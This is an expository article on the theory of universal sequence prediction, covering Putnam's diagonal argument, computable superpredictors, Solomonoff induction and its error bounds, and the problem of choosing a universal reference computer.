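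Could a weaker notion of computability rescue the universal predictor? Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, argues that it could not. A weighted mixture of all computable hypotheses meets the first condition but is not computable. Solomonoff's predictor, which the next section describes, starts from probabilities that a program can approximate from below. The program produces a rising series of lower bounds that approach the true value, but never reveals how close they are. However, the predictions are ratios of these probabilities, and a variant of Putnam's construction proves that no program can approximate the ratios from below:

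1. Suppose some program could. Write 1s until its lower bound on the probability of another 1 exceeds ½. This must happen, because 111… is computable and the predictor converges on it.
2. Write a 0. Then write 1s again until the bound exceeds ½ once more, write another 0, and continue in this way.
3. The resulting sequence is computable, so the predictor should converge on it. But it gives a 1 more than ½ just before each of infinitely many 0s, which is a contradiction.

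Weakening the notion of computability further does not help. If predictors may consult an oracle that reveals which programs halt, the original construction, given the same oracle, still defeats them, and the same holds at every further level of the standard hierarchy. In practice, anyone who uses the approximations must also decide when to stop refining them and announce a prediction. If a program makes that decision, the result is an ordinary computable predictor, which Putnam's construction defeats. Sterkenburg concludes that no universal prediction method can exist. This conclusion applies only to methods that someone could carry out, because without that requirement there are predictors that converge on every computable sequence.

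### Predictions made at random

A predictor that uses coin tosses to choose its guesses is not certain to be wrong each time, because the program that generates the sequence can compute the predictor's probabilities but not the result of each toss. The program can still output the bit that the predictor is less likely to guess, or either bit if both are equally likely, so each guess is wrong with probability at least ½.

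*Epistemology and theory of machine learning* (Sterkenburg, 2023) gives an example in which the predictor's successive probabilities for a 1 are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4, and the sequence begins 1, 0, 1. The predictor gets all three bits right with probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.04, whereas a fair coin would do so with probability 0.125. Departing from even odds always makes the predictor do worse on the sequence built to defeat it. A fair coin is wrong half the time on average on every sequence, so no sequence can force all predictors to be wrong more often than that.

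A program may know the predictor's probabilities only approximately, in which case it can't always tell which side of ½ they are on. Leshem (2026), in *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor*, handles this by estimating each probability to within 1/6, which makes every guess wrong with probability at least 1/3. Finer estimates bring this as close to ½ as one likes. Meanwhile, a predictor that has the program for the sequence makes no errors at all. (A later section covers what random forecasts can guarantee against an opponent.)

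### How complex a powerful predictor must be

A computable predictor might still learn every reasonably simple sequence. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Shane Legg (2006) asked how complex such a predictor would have to be. Here, a predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making errors, and complexity means Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program.

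A very short predictor can learn some very complex sequences. The rule "always predict 0" learns any finite string followed by 0s forever, however complicated the string. But a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have complexity of at least n, give or take a constant. This is because the sequence that defeats a predictor has a program only slightly longer than the predictor's own. If the predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n, the sequence that defeats it must be more complex than n, so the predictor's own complexity cannot be much less than n.

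Legg also shows how to build a predictor that almost reaches this limit. It stores a number h, the count of programs of length n or less that write an infinite sequence. To predict a bit, it runs all programs of length n or less in parallel until h of them have written output as far as that bit. It then copies the prediction of the first program whose output matches the history. Programs that stall are eliminated once the history is longer than their output, and other wrong programs are eliminated when their output fails to match. Because the predictor waits for only h programs, it never gets stuck waiting for one that has stalled. There are fewer than 2^(n+1) programs of length n or less, so writing down h takes about n bits, and the whole predictor has complexity of at most n plus a small multiple of log₂ n. A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to a million bits therefore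 needs about a million bits itself, even with unlimited time and data.

Beyond some complexity, it is also impossible to prove that such a predictor works. For each n, infinitely many statements of the form "program p learns every sequence of complexity up to n" are true. But if n is large enough, a formal system that can express these statements and proves only true ones cannot prove any of them. If it could, a short program could search through all proofs in order, stop at the first proof of such a statement, and output p. This program needs only the rules of the system and the number n, so its length is a constant plus roughly log₂ n. The complexity of p would then be no more than that length, which for large n contradicts the fact that it must be about n. Legg estimates that for reasonable formal systems, the limit is around n = 1,000.

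The h in the recipe is less than 2^(n+1), so we could write one candidate program for each possible value of h and be certain that at least one works. But above the limit, the system cannot prove that any particular candidate works.

The sequences that require such complex predictors take an enormous amount of time to compute. Legg describes a short predictor that learns every sequence whose nth bit takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute for all large enough n. After n bits, it runs every program of length n or less for 2^(n+1) steps and uses the first one that matches the history to predict the next bit. Any other computable time limit would also work. The sequence that defeats this predictor takes longer than the limit to compute, because computing it means running the predictor.

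This is little help to someone who needs a fast predictor, because the sequence that defeats it can be produced almost as quickly as the predictor runs.

### Comparing successes with failures

For each predictor, Putnam's construction produces one sequence on which that predictor fails. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, compares the set of all sequences on which a predictor succeeds with the set of all sequences on which it fails.

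If success means that the errors eventually stop, any predictor, computable or not, succeeds on a countable set of sequences and fails on an uncountable one. After the last error, the sequence follows the predictor's own guesses, so the finite string up to that point determines the rest. The sequences on which the predictor succeeds can therefore be put in a numbered list, because finite strings can, but no such list can include every infinite sequence.

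If success only requires the share of errors to approach zero, counting the sequences a predictor succeeds on no longer shows that they are rare. The rule "always predict 1" succeeds on any sequence that has arbitrary bits at positions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and 1s everywhere else, and there are as many of these as there are infinite sequences altogether. Belot therefore turns to topology, where mathematicians treat the members of "meagre" sets as extremely rare.

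Meagre sets can be defined by a game in which two players build an infinite sequence by taking turns to add a finite block of bits, of any length. The first player wants the finished sequence to belong to a certain set, and the second wants to keep it out. The set is meagre exactly when the second player has a strategy that always wins. If the set consists of the sequences on which a predictor succeeds, the second player can double the length of the string at every turn by adding bits that the predictor gets wrong. After each of these turns, the predictor has been wrong on at least half of the bits so far, whatever the first player has written. Its share of errors never approaches zero, so the set is meagre.

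A meagre set can have probability one. If we toss a fair coin forever, the share of heads approaches ½ with probability one, yet the set of sequences with this property is meagre, because the second player can keep adding long runs of heads. Belot's results don't depend on a prior, which is an advantage, but for the same reason we can't use them to work out which sequences are likely to occur.

If the predictor and the sequences must all be computable, the sets of successes and failures are both countable, so they can't be distinguished by ordinary topology either. Belot separates them with a stricter notion, "effectively meagre", which requires the second player's winning strategy to be a program. The doubling strategy can be written as a program because it only needs to run the predictor, so the set of successes is effectively meagre. But so is every class of sequences defined by a limit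 on computing time. Legg's short predictor succeeds only on an effectively meagre set, even though that set includes every sequence that anyone could compute in practice.

There is also no best predictor. Flipping all of a predictor's answers gives another predictor that succeeds on entirely different sequences. A computable predictor can also be extended to cover any family of sequences that a program can list, without losing any sequence it already learns. The extended predictor switches between the old method and a search through the family each time it makes an error. The switching stops if either method would eventually make no more errors. This extension can cover the sequence that defeats the old predictor, but a different sequence will defeat the extended one.

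### Classes that a program can list

The diagonal argument does not rule out a computable predictor that competes with a smaller class of predictors, provided a program can list them all and each one always gives an answer. Leshem constructs one for the primitive recursive predictors, which are programs where the number of times each loop repeats is fixed before the loop starts. Such programs always halt, and their form alone shows that they belong to the class, so the class is easy to list. It is also very large, including every predictor with a fixed finite memory as well as predictors that search the whole history and may take astronomically long to do so.

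The "superpredictor" works through a numbered list of these predictors, P₀, P₁, P₂ and so on:

1. Predictor Pₑ joins after e(e + 1)/2 steps, with a starting weight of 1/((e + 1)(e + 2)). At any moment only finitely many predictors are active, which keeps the calculation finite.
2. The superpredictor's probability for a 1 is the weighted average of the active predictors' probabilities.
3. After each bit, every active predictor's weight shrinks exponentially with its expected errors so far. For the time before it joined, a predictor carries the superpredictor's own errors.

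For every sequence, every e and every number of steps N, Leshem proves that

expected errors of the superpredictor ≤ expected errors of Pₑ + e(e + 1)/2 + √N × (ln((e + 1)(e + 2)) + 0.43).

The superpredictor makes at most about 5,200 more errors than P₉, for example, in a million steps. The extra errors per step go to zero for every predictor in the list, so on any primitive recursive sequence the fraction of the superpredictor's predictions that are wrong also goes to zero. The growth with √N is unavoidable. On N fair coin tosses, every predictor makes N/2 errors on average, but the better in hindsight of "always 0" and "always 1" makes fewer, by an average amount proportional to √N.

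The guarantee can take a very long time to become useful. A simple ordering might put a 100-bit program at roughly position 2^100 in the list. A predictor at that position joins only after about 10^60 steps, and until then the bound doesn't cover how the superpredictor compares with it.

The result is stronger for data from a computable random source with stable statistics (technically, a stationary ergodic source). On typical data from such a source, the superpredictor's long-run error rate is the lowest that any computable predictor can achieve, whether or not that predictor is in the list.

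The superpredictor is computable but cannot be primitive recursive. If it were, the sequence that defeats it would also be primitive recursive, and the list would contain a perfect predictor for that sequence. Leshem also constructs a computable sequence on which every primitive recursive predictor is wrong half the time in the long run, while a superpredictor's share of errors goes to zero. Each successive block of the sequence is chosen so that more of the listed predictors get about half of it wrong. The superpredictor succeeds because its list includes lookup tables that store longer and longer beginnings of the sequence. A combination of predictors can therefore do far better than any of its members, but the proof depends on an ordering of the list that suits the sequence, and the combination may do worse with a different ordering.

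The same method works for larger classes, such as all predictors that provably halt on every input under a standard set of axioms for arithmetic. But every such class leaves out some computable predictors, including the perfect predictor for the sequence that defeats the class's superpredictor.

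## A sequence produced by an unknown program

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that does nearly as well as any computable predictor but is not itself computable. His method, Solomonoff induction, predicts with a weighted mixture of all programs. If some program produces the sequence, the mixture's total error over the infinite sequence is finite, with an upper bound set by that program's length.

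### Three predictors and four bits

A mixture is a weighted average of predictors whose weights change as the data arrive. Take three predictors for a sequence of bits:

- Ones is certain that every bit is 1.
- Alternator is certain that the sequence is 101010…
- Coin gives each bit a probability of ½.

Their starting weights are ½, ¼ and ¼, so the mixture's probability that the first bit is 1 is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 1 + ¼ × ½ = 0.875. If the first bit is 1, the weights become ½, ¼ and ⅛ before rescaling. If the sequence continues 1010, the calculation runs as follows.

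| Bits so far | Ones | Alternator | Coin | Mixture's probability for the bit that comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.875 (for a 1) |
| 1 | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.143 | 0.357 (for a 0) |
| 10 | 0 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.900 (for a 1) |
| 101 | 0 | 0.889 | 0.111 | 0.944 (for a 0) |

The second bit eliminates Ones, and after the fourth, Alternator has 94% of the weight. Multiplying the four probabilities in the last column gives the mixture's probability for the whole string, 17/64. We get the same number by averaging the predictors' probabilities for the whole string, using their starting weights: ½ × 0 + ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 1/16 = 17/64. Updating the weights after each bit therefore gives the same probability as averaging once with the starting weights.

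### A bound that holds for every sequence

Write νᵢ(x) for the probability that predictor i gives to the string x, wᵢ for its starting weight, and ξ(x) for the mixture's probability. Then

ξ(x) = w₁ν₁(x) + w₂ν₂(x) + w₃ν₃(x) + …

None of the terms is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of them:

ξ(x) ≥ wᵢ × νᵢ(x).

This property is called dominance. The log loss of a predictor on x is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to x, so taking logarithms to base 2 turns dominance into

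log loss of the mixture ≤ log loss of predictor i + log₂(1/wᵢ).

Alternator started with a weight of ¼, so the mixture's log loss can exceed Alternator's by at most 2 bits, however long the sequence. On 1010, Alternator's loss is 0 and the mixture's is 1.91 bits. If the sequence had begun 100, only Coin would be left. The mixture would have given 100 a probability of 1/32, for a loss of 5 bits compared with Coin's 3. From then on, the two would make identical predictions.

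The derivation assumes nothing about where x came from. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that an adversary may choose it. The list of predictors can be infinite, provided the weights sum to at most one.

The limit is a constant, unlike the √N in Leshem's bound, because log loss penalizes false certainty. A predictor that assigns probability 1 to a 0 has an infinite loss as soon as a 1 appears, so it can't finish ahead on coin tosses by luck.

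### All programs, weighted by length

Using all programs for some universal computer as the predictors covers every computable sequence. A program of ℓ bits gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and each further bit halves the weight.

There are 2^ℓ strings of ℓ bits, so if every string counted as a separate program, each length would contribute a total weight of 1 and the sum would be infinite. Rathmanner and Hutter avoid this by counting only minimal programs. A program is minimal for x if its output begins with x but would no longer do so if the program lost any bits from its end. The universal probability of x is

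M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all minimal programs p for x.

M(x) is also the probability that the computer's output begins with x if coin tosses supply its input. A given ℓ-bit program appears at the start of the input with probability 2^(−ℓ), and two minimal programs for x can't both appear there, because neither is the beginning of the other. The sum is therefore at most 1.

The coin tosses make all inputs of a given length equally likely, but short programs get more weight because more inputs begin with them. A 10-bit program begins 2^20 of the 30-bit inputs, while a 30-bit program begins only one. Rathmanner and Hutter see this as a fundamental justification for Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations.

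The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A string of a thousand 9s has low complexity, because a program can print "9" in a loop. The shortest program that prints a thousand random digits is usually about as long as one that contains all the digits. Most strings can't be shortened much either, because there are fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one in 1,024 strings of n bits can be shortened by more than 10 bits. The digits of π look random too, but their complexity is low, because a short program can calculate them.

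The shortest program for x usually contributes most of M(x), since a program 20 bits longer contributes only about a millionth as much. M(x) is therefore usually close to 2^(−K(x)). Both quantities depend on the choice of universal computer, which the next section discusses.

### What a 100-bit program guarantees

Suppose a 100-bit program produces the sequence. For every string the sequence starts with, that program or some beginning of it is minimal, so the mixture gives the string a probability of at least 2^(−100).

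That probability is the product of the probabilities the mixture gave to the successive bits. Whenever the mixture gives the true bit a probability of ½ or less, the product falls by at least half. It never rises, because no factor exceeds 1. So this can happen at most 100 times, even though the sequence is infinite. The same reasoning works for other thresholds:

- The mixture gives the true bit a probability of 0.9 or less at most 657 times.
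- It gives the true bit a probability of 0.99 or less at most 6,896 times.
- The probabilities it fails to give to the true bits add up to at most 100 × ln 2, or about 69.

Someone who always guesses the bit to which the mixture gives the higher probability will therefore make at most 100 errors. The sequence that Putnam's construction builds against the majority rule has a short program, so the mixture quickly learns to predict it. The same is true of the sequence built against any other short computable predictor.

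### Random sources

A source may also be random, like a coin that lands heads three times out of four. The mixture already includes such sources, because a program can use the rest of its input as a supply of fair coin tosses. A program can imitate this coin by reading two tosses for each output bit, printing 0 for tails if both tosses are tails and 1 for heads otherwise. Rathmanner and Hutter explain that M equals, up to a constant factor, a mixture over all random sources whose probabilities a program can approximate from below.

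No predictor can call every toss of the biased coin correctly, so the aim is to match the true probabilities. Let μ be the source and w its weight in the mixture. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that

the expected sum, over all steps, of (mixture's probability of a 1 − μ's probability of a 1)² ≤ ½ ln(1/w).

Milovanov (2020), in *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequences*, outlines the proof:

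1. By dominance, ln(μ(x)/M(x)) is never more than ln(1/w), so its average over strings drawn from μ isn't either.
2. This average is the expected extra log loss from predicting with the mixture instead of μ, and it is the sum of the expected extra losses at each step.
3. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, the expected extra loss at each step is at least twice the squared difference between the two probabilities.

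With a weight of 2^(−100), the right-hand side is about 35. Over an infinite sequence, the expected number of steps at which the mixture's probability is off by 0.1 or more is therefore at most 3,466, so the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. The source doesn't have to produce independent bits or have stable statistics.

A bound on the expected error still allows a small chance of a very large error. *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences* (Hutter and Muchnik, 2007) bounds that chance. It measures the difference between two predictions by the Hellinger distance, which is the sum, over the possible next bits, of the squared difference between the square roots of the two probabilities. The chance that these distances add up to ln(1/w) + c or more over all steps is at most e^(−c/2). With the same 100-bit weight, the chance of a total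 above 90 is less than 1 in 20,000.

Good probabilities also lead to good decisions. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of cancer, a missed cancer costs 1, and unnecessary treatment costs 0.01. Treating has an expected cost of 0.009 and not treating has one of 0.1, so the right decision is to treat, although the patient is probably healthy. Rathmanner and Hutter consider someone who makes such choices repeatedly using the mixture's probabilities, with costs between 0 and 1. They compare this person's total expected cost with that of someone who knows μ:

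(√cost with the mixture − √cost with μ)² ≤ 2 ln(1/w).

If the informed decision-maker has a total loss of 100,000 after a million decisions, the one using the mixture loses at most about 7,600 more, again with a weight of 2^(−100). This result holds only if the decisions do not affect the data. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, extended the mixture to agents whose actions affect the data, which a later section covers.

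If a coin's bias is a number that no program can compute, the source isn't in the mixture. But a computable predictor can estimate the bias from the tosses so far, as Laplace's rule does by predicting heads with probability (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2). The mixture's log loss exceeds that of Laplace's rule by at most a constant. More generally, if some computable predictor has low log loss on a source, computable or not, so does the mixture.

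### Programs that stop producing output

The mixture has to include programs that print a few bits and then stall, because no program can filter out exactly those programs. Suppose the mixture contained three programs. One, with weight ½, prints 111…; another, with weight ¼, prints 101010…; and the third, also with weight ¼, prints one 1 and then stalls. After the first 1, the mixture gives another 1 a probability of ½ and a 0 a probability of ¼. The remaining ¼ is the probability that no further bit comes.

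A function that gives strings probabilities in this way is a semimeasure. It gives the empty string at most 1, and for every string x it satisfies

ν(x0) + ν(x1) ≤ ν(x).

A semimeasure is an ordinary probability measure if equality always holds and the empty string gets exactly 1. The dominance bound applies to semimeasures too, because it only requires the terms of the sum to be nonnegative.

Solomonoff also proposed rescaling the two probabilities at each step so that they add up to one, which in the example makes them ⅔ and ⅓. Some researchers have interpreted the missing probability as the chance that the world ends. Sterkenburg objects that if any prediction problem can be encoded as a sequence of bits, the end of the world could be encoded in the sequence too. He sees semimeasures mainly as a formal device that lets the class of hypotheses contain its own mixture.

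### Approximating the mixture

M cannot be computable, because if it were, Putnam's construction would defeat its predictions. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* gives the more general result that a semimeasure cannot dominate all computable measures if a program can calculate it to any desired accuracy.

A program can still approximate M from below. At stage s, it runs the computer for s steps on each of the 2^s inputs of s bits and finds the fraction whose output begins with x. As s grows, this fraction never falls, and it approaches M(x). The size of the remaining gap stays unknown because programs that haven't yet printed x may do so later. Kolmogorov complexity can similarly be approximated from above, by tracking the shortest program found so far that prints x.

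The predictions are ratios of such values, so their estimates can fall as well as rise. Suppose at some stage the estimates are 0.02 for M(x1) and 0.03 for M(x), so that the estimated probability of a 1 is ⅔. If more programs then print x followed by 0, the estimate for M(x) might rise to 0.06, and the estimated probability of a 1 would fall to ⅓. The estimates converge to the right value, but a later estimate can be worse than an earlier one.

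A mixture of only computable probability measures would have no missing probability. But Hutter and Muchnik show that, for their version of this mixture, no program can even produce estimates that converge to the right values. Sterkenburg still argues that if the predictor doesn't have to be computable, this mixture is the more natural choice, because it assumes only that the data come from a computable source.

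### When the errors come

A limit on the total number of errors doesn't determine when they happen. A program can print 0s while it runs some other program q, and switch to 1s if q halts. Such a program is only slightly longer than q. By the time q halts, the mixture may have predicted 0 correctly for an enormous number of steps, and it will give the first 1 a very low probability. No computable function of a program's length gives an upper limit on how long the program can run before it halts. So even someone who knows that a 100-bit program produces the sequence has no general way to calculate a step after which there will be no more errors.

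The mixture's probability for a 0 also never reaches zero, however long the run of 1s. After n 1s in a row, it is within a constant factor of 2^(−K(n)), where K(n) is the complexity of the number n. This probability doesn't fall steadily, because some large numbers are simple. It is higher after a run of 1,000,000 than after a run of 982,093, although tiny in both cases. Rathmanner and Hutter defend this behaviour by arguing that patterns in the world are more likely to change at simple numbers. They add that an observer who has lost count would average over many values of n, which smooths out the peaks.

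Rathmanner and Hutter also give a bound on the errors still to come. After n observations, the expected sum of future Hellinger distances is at most

(K(μ given the observations) + K(n)) × ln 2 + a constant,

where K(μ given the observations) is the length of the shortest program that describes the source with the observations available as input. For example, suppose a sequence repeats one image whose shortest description is a million bits long. At the start, the bound is about 700,000. After one complete image it is small, because a short program can copy what has already appeared. If the source is about to do something unrelated to its past, the bound stays high. It therefore does not assume that the future resembles the past, but it gives a low limit only if the past contains most of the information needed to describe the source. An observer who doesn't know μ can't work out which case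 applies.

### A free lunch in classification

In the sequence setting, the predictor learns the right answer after every guess. A classifier trained on a fixed set of examples gets no corrections after training, so a limit on total errors is less useful. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) examines what a preference for simple functions achieves for such a classifier.

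Their first result concerns an average over all functions from n-bit inputs to the labels 0 and 1. Instead of equal weights, each function has the weight that the rescaled version of M gives to its list of labels. The learner sees all the labels except k, where k stays fixed as n grows. If n is large enough, there is a learner whose average error on the unseen inputs is below ½:

1. If every label it has seen is 1, the learner answers 1 for the rest.
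2. Otherwise, it answers all 0s or all 1s, whichever has the lower average error over the remaining functions. Each of these answers is right where the other is wrong, so the better one has an average error of at most ½.
3. The function that always gives 1 has a short program, so its weight stays above some positive number δ for every n. The learner makes no errors on it.
4. Another 2^k − 1 functions also give 1 on all the seen inputs, but their combined weight goes to zero as n grows. The errors on them eventually become too small to cancel the gain from step 3.

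With equal weights, the function in step 3 would count no more than each of the alternatives in step 4, and the gain would disappear. Lattimore and Hutter call the result "extremely weak". For example, with 20-bit inputs and k = 10, the learner would have seen 1,048,566 of the 1,048,576 labels.

Their second result is more useful, and it holds for each target separately instead of on average. The classifier picks the simplest function that fits the training examples, where a function's complexity is minus the logarithm of the probability that M gives to its list of labels when the inputs are available. If someone picks the training inputs at random, and they are a small share of a large and simply described set, then

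share of errors on the other inputs ≲ 2 × complexity of the target / number of training examples.

If the target has a complexity of 10,000 bits, a million examples out of a hundred million inputs are enough for an error of about 2%. A target with no pattern has a complexity about as large as the number of inputs, so the bound is useless.

The choice of training inputs matters. Suppose the inputs are the 16 strings of four bits, and the label of each is its first bit. If the training examples are the eight strings that begin with 0, every label is 0, and the simplest function that fits probably gives 0 everywhere. It is then wrong on all eight of the others. If tosses of a coin decide which inputs to label, the classifier will probably find the right rule. (This ignores the choice of universal computer, which can matter a lot in such small examples.)

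The proof uses the fact that a random choice of inputs can't be compressed. The chosen function agrees with the target on every training input, so any input where the two differ wasn't in the training set. If they differed on many inputs, the pair of functions would rule out so many that the training set could be described more briefly than a random set can be. The classifier is not computable either, though Lattimore and Hutter suggest approximating it with standard compression programs.

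### Random sequences on which the mixture fails

Convergence with probability 1 allows exceptions, as long as their total probability is zero. A fair coin could land heads forever, and the mixture would then predict heads with near certainty instead of giving it a probability of ½. This exception is harmless, since nobody would call the sequence random. A sequence is Martin-Löf random for a source μ if it passes every test of randomness that a program can carry out, such as having the right long-run frequencies. Leonid Levin showed that this happens exactly when M(x)/μ(x) stays below some fixed number for every beginning x of the sequence. His result suggests that the mixture converges on every random sequence, but the proof of this in the standard textbook on Kolmogorov complexity was wrong.

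Hutter and Muchnik proved that some universal mixtures fail on a random sequence. In Milovanov's simple account of the counterexample, the source is a fair coin, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that a program can approximate from below and whose binary digits are random. One such number is the probability that a program chosen by coin tosses halts. A predictor Q spreads its probability evenly over the numbers below α. Whenever the next digit of α is 0, putting a 1 there would give a number above α, so Q assigns probability 1 to the 0, while the source assigns it ½.

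A universal mixture can give Q a weight of 8/9. The mixture then gives the true digit a probability of at least ⅔ wherever α has a 0 followed by a 1, which happens at a fixed share of positions forever. But by Levin's condition, its losses on other digits must offset its advantage over the source on these, apart from a constant.

A fair coin produces exactly this sequence with probability zero, so the failure doesn't affect the guarantee for random sources. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) left open whether some universal mixture converges on all random sequences. In 2013, Lattimore and Hutter proved that a wide class of universal mixtures does not.

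Predictors that aren't universal can do better in this respect. Hutter and Muchnik constructed a semimeasure, which a program can approximate from below, that converges on every random sequence of every computable source. It succeeds because it excludes hypotheses like Q, and so it doesn't dominate all the semimeasures that M does. Milovanov's predictor uses one hypothesis at a time. Among all computable measures Q, it selects the one with the smallest value of

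3K(Q) + log₂(1/Q(x)),

where x is the data so far, and predicts with that measure until another has a smaller value. On a random sequence, only finitely many measures are ever selected, and those that don't suit the sequence eventually drop out. The expected sum of squared errors is finite, but Milovanov's limit on it is proportional to K × 2^(1.5K), where K is the complexity of the source, whereas Solomonoff's is proportional to K. For a source with a complexity of 100 bits, the additional factor is 2^150. Milovanov does not know whether the true figure is anywhere near that large.

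## Choosing the universal prior for prediction

The length of the program that generates a sequence limits the errors of Solomonoff's predictor, but that length depends on which universal computer runs the program. Each of the infinitely many universal computers has its own universal prior M. All of these priors give positive probability to every finite string, but they can give very different probabilities to the next symbol.

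### What a translator costs

For any universal computer U and any other computer V, some string of bits, a translator, makes U treat whatever follows it as a program for V. If the shortest translator has c bits, then for every string x,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c and M_U(x) ≥ 2^(−c) × M_V(x).

This is the invariance theorem, in which the constant c depends on the two computers but not on x. If V is also universal, the theorem holds with U and V exchanged, though the constant may be very different. As with the dominance bound, taking logarithms shows that a predictor using M_U loses at most c bits more than one using M_V on any sequence.

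A constant of 1,000 bits comes to one bit per observation over a thousand observations, but only a thousandth of a bit per observation over a million. Sterkenburg accepts that the choice of computer is harmless in this sense. If we fix two computers and let the sequence grow, the difference per bit between its complexities on the two computers shrinks to zero. But if we fix the sequence and then choose the computers, the total difference can be as large as we like.

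The constant can cost real errors. Let U be an ordinary universal computer, and let V work as follows:

- V reads its input until it finds the first 1. If this is at position j, with j no greater than 1,000, V prints j − 1 zeros and then 1s forever.
- If the first thousand bits are all 0, V runs the rest of its input as a program for U.

V is universal, since a thousand 0s placed before any program for U serve as the translator. Suppose the data are 000… and coin tosses supply V's input. Half of all inputs start with a 1 and make V print a 1 first. Of the inputs that start with a 0, half have a 1 next and make V print 01…, and so on. So at each of the first 1,000 steps, at least half of the remaining weight is on a 1. The programs for U add a little more weight to the 1, which makes it the more probable bit. Always guessing the more probable bit under M_V therefore produces 1,000 errors in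 a row. On U, a program of perhaps 20 bits prints 000…, so the same rule with M_U would make at most 20 errors.

If the data set ends after 1,000 bits, M_V predicts none of them correctly. A larger data set would help, but we could have built V with any number in place of 1,000. A short program for U can carry out V's two rules, so the constant in the other direction is small and M_U never does much worse than M_V.

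### Priors that fit any preference

Ebtekar and colleagues point out that a universal prior can distribute its probability arbitrarily over the sequences of any fixed length, a result they credit to Leike and Hutter. A simple construction comes as close as we like to any given distribution:

1. Write a table that gives each string of n bits whatever probability you prefer, with a total of one.
2. Build a computer that starts by reading ten bits. If they are all 0, it runs the rest of its input on U.
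3. Otherwise, it uses the rest of its input as coin tosses to draw a string from the table, and prints that string.

Ten tosses all give 0 with probability 1/1,024, so the new prior is within 1/1,024 of the table for every string of n bits. It is still universal, because the computer can run every program for U.

For example, suppose 0 stands for a green emerald and 1 for a blue one, and the table assigns all its probability to ten 0s followed by ten 1s. After ten green emeralds, this universal prior assigns a probability of more than 99.9% to the next one being blue.

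A few more green emeralds correct this bias, however, because the translator to U has only ten bits, so this prior's log loss exceeds that of M_U by at most ten bits. A universal prior can start with any bias, but the more evidence the bias must withstand, the longer the translator its computer needs to simulate other computers. For a bias to persist through a thousand simple observations against it, the translator must be about a thousand bits long, as it is for V.

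### The search for a natural computer

Rathmanner and Hutter regard such computers as pathological, like a machine with a long arbitrary number wired into its hardware. They ask for a natural reference computer and suggest that the assembly language of a real processor comes close. Their test for naturalness is the "short compiler assumption", which says that for any two natural systems, each has a short program that can interpret all the other's programs.

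U needs only a short program to interpret V, but V needs a thousand bits to interpret U, so they can't both be natural. The assumption doesn't determine which one to discard, and someone who took V as the standard would discard U. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that looking for the most natural standard is circular.

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to avoid this circularity by ranking computers by how hard they are for other computers to imitate, on the idea that unnatural computers are hard to imitate. For example, an ordinary computer gives a string of a million random bits a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). A rigged computer can give the same string a probability above ½ if it prints the whole string when the first input bit is 0, and runs the ordinary computer on the remaining input when the first bit is 1. The rigged computer needs only one extra bit to imitate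 the ordinary one, whereas the ordinary one needs the million bits of the string to imitate the rigged one.

To turn this into weights, Müller defined a random walk over universal computers. Feeding a bit to a universal computer produces a machine that behaves as the original would after reading that bit. If only one of the two bits produces a universal machine, the walk moves to that machine. If both do, a coin toss decides between them. If the walk spent a stable share of its time at each computer in the long run, those shares would be natural weights, and averaging the computers' priors with them would give a single prior.

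Müller proved that no such stable shares exist. His proof uses an endless chain of universal computers. The ith reads i bits and returns to an ordinary computer only if all of them are 0. Otherwise it turns into the next computer in the chain. The probability of never leaving is at least

(1 − ½) × (1 − ¼) × (1 − ⅛) × … ≈ 0.289.

V works in much the same way, since only a long run of 0s leads back to U. Some restricted sets of computers do have stable shares, but the resulting weights depend on which set is chosen.

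Müller also gives a more general argument that every other attempt will fail. Applying a computable rule that swaps strings with one another to the output of every computer doesn't change how the computers imitate each other, but it may exchange simple strings with complicated ones. This is Goodman's emerald problem again, because the pattern of imitation gives no reason to prefer "always green" to "green and then blue". Müller's later work on deriving physics from algorithmic probability, *Law without law* (2017), picks an arbitrary universal computer and relies on the invariance theorem.

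### Neth's dilemma

Supporters of the universal prior also argue that the choice of computer stops mattering in the long run. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that this defence conflicts with the usual answer to the objection that nobody can compute the prior.

The first defence uses a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. If two priors give probability zero to exactly the same events, their predictions converge as data accumulate, with probability 1 under either prior. Universal priors, rescaled into ordinary probabilities, meet this condition because each dominates the others. The answer to the second objection is that computable approximations are good enough in practice.

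But a usable approximation is itself a computable prior, so Putnam's construction produces a computable sequence to which the approximation gives probability zero. Two approximations can give probability zero to different computable sequences, and then the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins no longer applies.

One crude computable prior treats every bit as a fair coin toss. Another gives half its weight to the sequence 000… and half to fair coin tosses. If the data are all 0s, the first always gives the next 0 a probability of ½. The second gives it more than 99.9% after ten 0s, and the gap between them never narrows. Neth cites a more general 2018 result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart. If one prior gives an event positive probability and another gives it zero, the first must also give positive probability to the same evidence driving the two to maximal disagreement.

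Accepting only approximations with the same blind spots would rule out some computable sequences in advance, which is the kind of assumption the universal prior was supposed to avoid. Agreeing on a universal computer wouldn't be enough either, because there are different ways to approximate the same prior.

Someone might still adopt an uncomputable prior as their real opinion and use the approximations only for calculation. Neth doubts this is possible, since any physical agent seems able to represent and act on only computable priors.

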